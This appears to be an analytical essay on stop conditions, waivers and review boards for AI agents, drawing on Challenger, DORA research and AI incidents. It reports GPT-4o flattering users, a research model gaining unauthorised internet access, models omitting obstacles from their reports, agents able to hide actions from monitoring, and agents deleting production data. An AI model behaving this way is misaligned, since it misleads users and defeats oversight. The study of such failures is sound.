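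Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. One executive, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then rejoined the call and recommended launching. Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". On earlier flights Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready, and Lund said he didn't notice the reversal until days afterwards.

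Nobody could have met the new standard of proving the launch unsafe. Brian Russell, another Thiokol manager, told NPR 40 years later that this kind of proof means showing that the part will fail, as The Public's Radio reports. The engineers believed only that the cold made failure more likely. After the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that it would have been wrong to claim proof that every seal would fail, because five of them held.

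Mulloy's position was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint, and Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He had test results showing that an O-ring sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. Engineers had also found soot past a seal after a launch at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause of leaks. Hardy said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, and Mulloy denied having told the company to reconsider. Critics of the commission think it dismissed too much of the evidence from Marshall's staff.

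However, the 24 flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. By the method the shop used for its refund trial, 24 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 12%. None of those flights had O-rings colder than 53°F, so NASA had no flight record for a launch this cold.

Late that night Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea. He didn't mention the argument about the seals, because he regarded it as settled at his own level and saw no need for a waiver. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that NASA wouldn't have launched if it had known about the argument.

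A project leader can just as easily shift the burden of proof at a review board by asking whether anyone can show that the agent has ever misused its key, since usually nobody can. Under the coding-agent rule described earlier, the question doesn't arise because the burden of proof stays with the team.

### Whether anyone should be able to override

The argument for allowing overrides is that delay can also harm people, and a fixed rule doesn't account for that harm. Suppose a serious flaw in a company's web servers becomes public on a Friday night. The company's agent could repair all 400 servers within an hour, while its engineers would need until Monday, but the agent's log server is down. A rule that never allows the agent to run without logs would leave customers' data exposed all weekend.

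Some of these victims are hard to identify. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 with tighter default limits on cybersecurity requests, it acknowledged that the limits would hold back some legitimate research into software flaws, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If the limits delay the discovery of a flaw by a month, the people whom criminals attack through it in that month will never know that the limits contributed.

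Supporters of fixed rules reply that the benefits of going ahead are usually visible and immediate, while a rare loss stays invisible until it happens. Suppose that waiving a rule saves a team £2,000 a week but carries a 1% chance each week of a £1 million loss. The expected loss is £10,000 a week, five times the saving, so the team should keep the rule. But if it waives the rule anyway, it has a 77% chance of saving £52,000 over six months and losing nothing. Everyone involved will then have seen the waiver go well, so the next request will look safer than the first, although the risk hasn't changed.

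People who decide case by case will lean towards going ahead, even if they are honest, and a deadline makes this worse. Whoever wrote the stop condition months earlier could consider rare losses without the pressure of a launch date.

This argument holds only for losses that are large and rare. If an agent's worst mistake costs £50 and shows up the same day, the team sees the losses as clearly as the benefits and can weigh them sensibly. For agents that could do serious damage, the organisation should apply the rule by default and allow only narrow waivers. The company with 400 exposed servers would struggle to defend a complete ban on waivers to its customers, and on the night its staff would probably ignore it.

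### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT. The update's main fault was sycophancy, as it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had plenty of measurements of the update's benefits but almost none of its sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. The testers' unease was the only reason to hold back the update, and OpenAI released it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

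The user trial was a poor test for this fault because people often enjoy flattery, at least for a few days. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting these measurements over the testers. With hindsight he is right, but a company would release very few models if it held back every one that seemed slightly off to someone.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, but it could not take back the advice the model had already given.

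Before this, the OpenAI evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company had used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. It then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good.

That promise is close to a stop condition, but two reviewers cannot check whether a model "felt slightly off." A board could make the promise firmer by letting testers demand a measurement. For example, if two testers objected to a model, the launch would wait until someone had turned their objection into a specific test and run it.

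### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

*OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in its next model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra.

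Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release an update called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users.

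Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI decided to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference, where it had presented new products in the past. OpenAI therefore enforced a stop when a launch would have been especially welcome, and it gave no new date for the model.

Outsiders have less information for judging how OpenAI lifted its stops. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had barred its models from the internet, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It disclosed all this on 23 October, three weeks later.

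The day before that disclosure, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that its rival Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. Few companies face stronger pressure to release a model, though no published evidence shows that the fundraising or Anthropic's share sale affected the decision.

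GPT-6.2 had a fault in one of the two areas that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the GPT-6.2 models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Infobae reports that OpenAI is still investigating why.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to go ahead. GPT-6.1 was reportedly also more deceptive than GPT-6, and GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. These comparisons are all with GPT-6, so they don't show whether it is. Unless OpenAI publishes a limit that it set before the tests, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

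OpenAI also built Control Room, a system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. This limits the harm a model can do inside the company but doesn't make the model's reports to users more complete.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

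The argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. This could happen, and a pledge that ignores it could make things worse. But under the new condition, Anthropic's duty to pause depends partly on how close its rivals are, which has no bearing on whether its own safeguards work. The duty also disappears in a close race, when every company is most tempted to cut corners. If all the leading developers adopted the same condition and none was clearly ahead, none would have to pause.

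Anthropic at least changed the policy openly, so critics could argue with the new text. They would have had much less to argue with if the company had kept the pledge and quietly waived it each time.

### A waiver that is hard to renew

The refund assistant can illustrate a better kind of waiver. In November, the data feed from the shop's warehouse fails, and the supplier needs two weeks to repair it. The program that compares refunds with warehouse records no longer works, so nothing stops the assistant within 15 minutes, and staff are back to checking every six hours. The support team asks to keep the assistant running through its busiest fortnight. The board could grant this waiver:

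| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement waived | Automatic comparison of refunds with warehouse records |
| Reason | Warehouse data feed down, repair due by 13 November |
| Owner | Head of finance |
| Period | 9:00 on 2 November to 9:00 on 16 November |
| Substitute safeguard | At most 20 refunds an hour, staff compare them with the warehouse's own screens every hour, no refunds overnight |
| Worst-case loss | £50 × 20 × 1 = £1,000, the same as before the fault |
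| At the end | The assistant's payment key expires and staff issue refunds |
| Count | First waiver of this requirement, second for this system this year |

The owner has to come from outside the team that wants the waiver. Mulloy had imposed the constraint on the shuttle's joint and could waive it himself, though he also ran the project that enforcing it would have delayed. But an owner who answers only for losses will refuse too often, because refusing has no downside for that person. The head of finance is a good choice because the same budget pays for both refund staff and fraud losses.

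A substitute safeguard must limit the same harm as the one it replaces. Here the lower rate and the hourly checks bring the worst-case loss back to £1,000. Without them, the assistant could pay out its whole daily limit of £3,000 before anyone checked. A promise to watch the assistant closely would not change either figure. If no substitute exists, for example when a fault gives an agent a key that can delete both the database and its backups, the board should refuse the waiver, however good the reason for it.

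The waiver should expire automatically. In this example, the payment service rejects the assistant's key from 9:00 on 16 November, and anyone who wants more time has to ask for it. If an employee had to switch the assistant off to end the waiver, that employee would face the same pressure as the board, probably alone and during a busy morning. Under M-25-21, someone must also confirm waivers each year, but a year is a long time for an agent that can write to production.

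Renewals need a limit as well. A 90-day waiver with six renewals runs for 630 days, and each renewal is easier to grant because nothing went wrong during the last one. The board could allow one renewal, with fresh evidence that the repair is under way. After that, the team would have to ask the full board to change the rule itself. If the requirement turns out to be unreasonable, the board should rewrite it for everyone.

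A published count would have shown Moore and Aldrich that Mulloy had waived the same constraint six times. Everyone who approves launches should see the count, and a public body should also publish it. The count should group waivers by requirement as well as by system. If 12 of 14 systems need a waiver from the same logging requirement, either the requirement is too strict or the organisation isn't taking logging seriously, and the board has to find out which.

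When waivers are strict, a team that can't get one may argue that the rule doesn't apply to its system. NASA's booster project left O-ring erosion out of the anomaly log without needing a waiver. The published count should therefore include every decision that a rule doesn't apply to a system, along with the name of the person who made it.

Emergencies need a faster waiver process. For the 400 servers on Friday night, the head of security on call could sign a waiver that lasts 24 hours. As the substitute safeguard, each server might keep its own record of the repair and copy it every few minutes to a machine the agent can't reach. An engineer would repair one server first and check that it still worked before letting the agent continue. The agent's credentials would expire on Saturday night, and on Monday the board would review the decision, including whether the log server should have had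 a backup.

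## Whether review gates reduce failures

Strict waivers and published counts are worth the trouble only if review prevents failures. The best-known research on this question comes from ordinary software, and it suggests that review by a change advisory board does not prevent them. In many companies, a change to live software needs approval from such a board, which is a committee from outside the team that wrote the change.

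### The DORA findings

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018, surveys people who build and run software. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* draws on almost 1,000 responses and sorts respondents into four groups by how often their teams release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a fault, and what share of their changes fail. The weakest group released no more than once a month, and about half of its changes caused a problem that someone had to fix.

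Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in this group if their organisation sent significant changes to an outside board or a senior manager for approval. The researchers also tested the main argument for such boards, that they make changes safer, and found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate.

*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book from the same research programme, similarly concluded that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

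DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release many changes at once. Suppose a team makes ten changes a week, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure. If it releases weekly, about 10% of its releases fail. If it has to wait for a monthly approval board and releases 40 changes together, about 33% fail. The team's code is no more faulty, but its engineers now have to search 40 changes for the cause of a failure, and rolling back the release removes the good changes too.

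This example also shows a weakness in the statistic. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines the failure rate per deployment, so a board that only delays changes will raise the rate without adding any faults.

The bigger problem is that the survey can't show what caused what. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so failing teams would have more boards even if the boards helped. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also did worse, and they probably have more boards and more tangled software.

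The sample is also limited, because DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It therefore mostly reached people who already knew DORA's preferred way of working. Respondents reported their own failure rates, and the weakest group was 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people. One sentence in the 2019 report says that earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that heavier approval was associated with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, because the report then says that its own finding of no benefit matches the same research.

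For a deployment review board, the most important limit of DORA's data is that it counts failures without accounting for their severity. A page that loads slowly for ten minutes and a deleted customer database each count as one failed change. Stop conditions are meant to prevent failures like the deleted database, which are too rare for a survey of this size to measure. If 1% of agents caused a serious loss each year and a review gate halved that rate, a study would need to follow about 4,700 agents with the gate and 4,700 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

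According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on *Accelerate*, requiring outside approval for every change was associated with worse performance, while requiring it only for high-risk changes had no significant relationship with performance. A stop condition is much closer to requiring approval only for high-risk changes, so the book's data gives little reason to abolish such a gate and no evidence that it works.

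All of this evidence predates agents that can change production by themselves. The key findings of DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people concern the use of AI and don't include a new test of change approval. People who used AI more reported that their teams delivered more changes but also that more deployments went wrong. DORA found no sign that heavier use of AI softened the harm from failed deployments, although some developers argue that the failures are acceptable because AI lets a team fix its mistakes faster. These results are a reason to check changes better, but they don't show whether a board should do the checking.

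In July 2026, DORA listed a newer report, on the return on investment from AI, but no annual survey for 2026. *DOP 365* (2026), an episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, dates that report to May and summarises it as a warning that organisations without clear workflows and strong reviews will amplify their existing chaos.

### Going around the gate

A review board that meets every second Tuesday delays the average change by a week, and a team with a broken checkout page won't wait that long.

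ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports LinearB's analysis of 2.7 million proposed code changes at 253 organisations. Changes written by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. In the best-performing organisations, teams accepted 79% of agents' changes within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In weaker organisations, they accepted 37% of agents' changes in that time. One reason ETN gives is that nobody may feel responsible for a change an agent wrote on its own.

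LinearB sells a product for this problem, so it benefits from reporting a large number. But *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a similar problem in a survey by JetBrains, which sells development tools. Teams using AI said the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to judge. They also had trouble tracking which changes came from AI, which makes it harder to review agents' work more closely.

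Neither company's figures count changes that skipped review altogether, which is different from waiting for it. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it also sells the automated replacement for those checks, but its figure describes what users did rather than what they told a survey.

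Adversa AI, a security company, reports that in June 2025 a user of the code editor Cursor was running it in "YOLO mode", which removes the approval step for each command. During a routine migration, the agent tried to delete some old files, failed, and then deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor. The user recovered some of the files from Google Drive and GitHub. Other users pointed out that Cursor had settings to block file deletion, which would probably have prevented the loss but were off by default. People who find approvals tedious will switch them off, but they have less reason to switch off a block on deleting files outside the project, because it interrupts them only when the agent tries to do that.

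Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends matching the level of review to the risk. Every change first goes through automated tests, and only those that pass can go to a reviewer. A change of model or an increase in autonomy then needs approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. AWS also advises testing rollback every quarter. It offers no measurements to show that tiered review reduces failures or keeps people from bypassing review, but the logic is sound, since a reviewer who gets only a few requests can read them all.

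DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, similarly lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake and recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. It also suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval. A board could publish that figure beside its count of waivers. If the waiting time doubles and the number of applications falls, teams have probably started bypassing the board.

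### Evidence that gates work

A review gate can stop a system, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It is hard to tell whether this reduces failures, because nobody can observe the harm a stopped system would have done.

For the same reason, the number of systems a committee refuses is hard to interpret. If a hospital committee turns down 20 of 100 algorithms, it may have been careful, received 20 poor applications, or blocked several tools that would have helped patients. The committee would learn more by comparing the failures of algorithms it approved with those of algorithms the hospital adopted before the committee existed. Duke Health's silent evaluations offer better evidence on each algorithm, because clinicians can compare its predictions with what happened to patients before anyone relies on it.

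A staged release limits the damage even if the reviewers missed the fault. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers and a fault affects one in 50. Releasing the faulty version to everyone would affect 200 customers. Releasing it to 5% first would affect ten, provided somebody notices the fault before the next stage. People may not notice a fault they enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

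### The four conditions and the incidents

The following table applies the four conditions to the incidents in earlier sections.

| Incident | Unmet condition | Could a check before launch have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion, 2026 | Excessive privileges, live write access, no rollback the owner could start | Yes, with a credential scan and a trial deletion |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | Live write access that the owners didn't know about | Yes, by writing a dummy row in development and looking for it in production |
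| Prisma deletion, 2026 | Excessive privileges, live write access, incomplete rollback | Yes, since the developer had openly connected the agent to the live database |
| Kiro outage, 2025 | Excessive privileges, live write access | Probably, by trying to delete a dummy environment with the agent's permissions |
| Meta forum advice, 2026 | Live write access to the forum | Partly; tests on the systems that were exposed would have found nothing |
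| Medicare portal, 2026 | Arguably excessive privileges; logs existed, but nobody examined them in time | Doubtful, since the agent's research probably needed web access |
| Copilot's missing log entries, 2025 | Missing audit log | Only if the test included the right kind of request |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | None | No; OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery |
| TV4's lost season, 2026 (agent's role disputed) | No working backup | Yes, with a restore drill |
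| Knight Capital, 2012 (no AI) | No safe rollback, live write access | Yes, by sending one flagged order to a server running the old code |

In six of the ten cases, counting Kiro, a fairly simple test could have found the defect without anyone having to predict what the agent would do. In IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), the security adviser George Gerchow makes a similar point about PocketOS. He is most scared by the fact that the agent's credentials authorised the deletion and that the same interface held the backups. An engineer could have established both facts beforehand.

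The table gives less support to the audit-log condition, because a missing log didn't cause any of the losses. This is partly because logs help people discover and limit harm rather than prevent it. Selection bias may also contribute, because a company without logs is less likely to discover an incident, let alone report it.

Selection also affects the evidence on the other conditions, because companies don't report the agents that hold a dangerous key for years and never use it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies give their agents excessive privileges, and ten companies lose a database, nine of them from the 900. The loss rate is 1% with or without excessive privileges, so these losses don't show that excessive privileges raise the risk, even though nine of the ten companies had granted them. Excessive privileges probably are that common, since most permissions granted to cloud accounts seem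 to go unused.

The case for the conditions therefore rests more on how each incident happened than on how many incidents fit them. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the volume if its token had lacked delete permission, no matter how many other companies grant tokens excessive permissions without trouble.

Hindsight also makes the tests look easier than they were. Anyone who knows about the Replit deletion would think to check whether two databases are the same one, but that check is much less obvious beforehand. A fairer study would give reviewers the files on 50 systems, some of which later failed, hide the outcomes, and count how many they refused among the systems that failed and among those that didn't.

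### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of such incidents comes from Cyera, a data security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and then reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation directly without an outside attacker.

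Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) belongs to a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. The dataset's three published categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Several of their examples are GitHub complaints from single users.

They also make mistakes about well-known cases. They say that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway and Crane both say it was recovered. They repeat the claim that AI tools caused two outages at AWS without mentioning that Amazon denies the second. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the kind of tracker that Cyera drew on, also reports significant data loss, in a summary labelled as AI-generated. If accounts of PocketOS, the most publicised case, contain an error like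 this, accounts of obscure cases may well contain more.

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to companies adopting coding agents. Since nobody knows how many agents were running in either period, the rise doesn't show that individual agents became more dangerous. Halamish and Tokarev also acknowledge that companies probably under-report broken access controls that cause no visible damage.

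The collection is still a useful catalogue of what goes wrong. Deletion of data or code is the most common kind of damage, with 65 cases, so a team with time for only one forbidden-call test should test deletion. But the cases are sorted by harm, so they don't show how many of the agents had passed a review, or how many reviewed agents caused no trouble.

### Automated checks and committee meetings

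DORA's survey supports automated checks more than boards, though the evidence has the same weaknesses as before. In 2019, 87% of the strongest group had automated tests of individual pieces of code, compared with 57% of the weakest. For automated tests of whether the software does what users need, the figures were 58% and 28%, and for tools connected to production monitoring, 57% and 13%. These gaps may exist because well-run companies are better at everything.

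Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is a more direct comparison. Its classifier blocked far more of the commands than the human testers did. The testers were approving commands one at a time in the middle of other work, so a committee with an hour to read one application might do much better. But it can't spend an hour on each of an agent's commands, or meet every time a developer saves a new key.

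Automated checks find only problems that someone has written a test for, so they missed the flattery in GPT-4o and some of the unfamiliar violations in Zabolotnii's trial.

The evidence supports automating the parts of a stop condition that software can check, such as whether a key can delete the database, whether the log matches the bank statement and whether last night's backup restores. These checks can run after every change, and a project leader can't change the result by arguing. A meeting is a poor way to establish such facts. DORA warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications, and at PocketOS even the founder didn't know what his token allowed.

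DORA would reserve review boards for decisions that trade speed against business risk. For agents, that means the board writes the stop conditions, sets the worst-case loss the organisation will accept and rules on waivers. It should also hear testers' concerns that nobody can measure yet.
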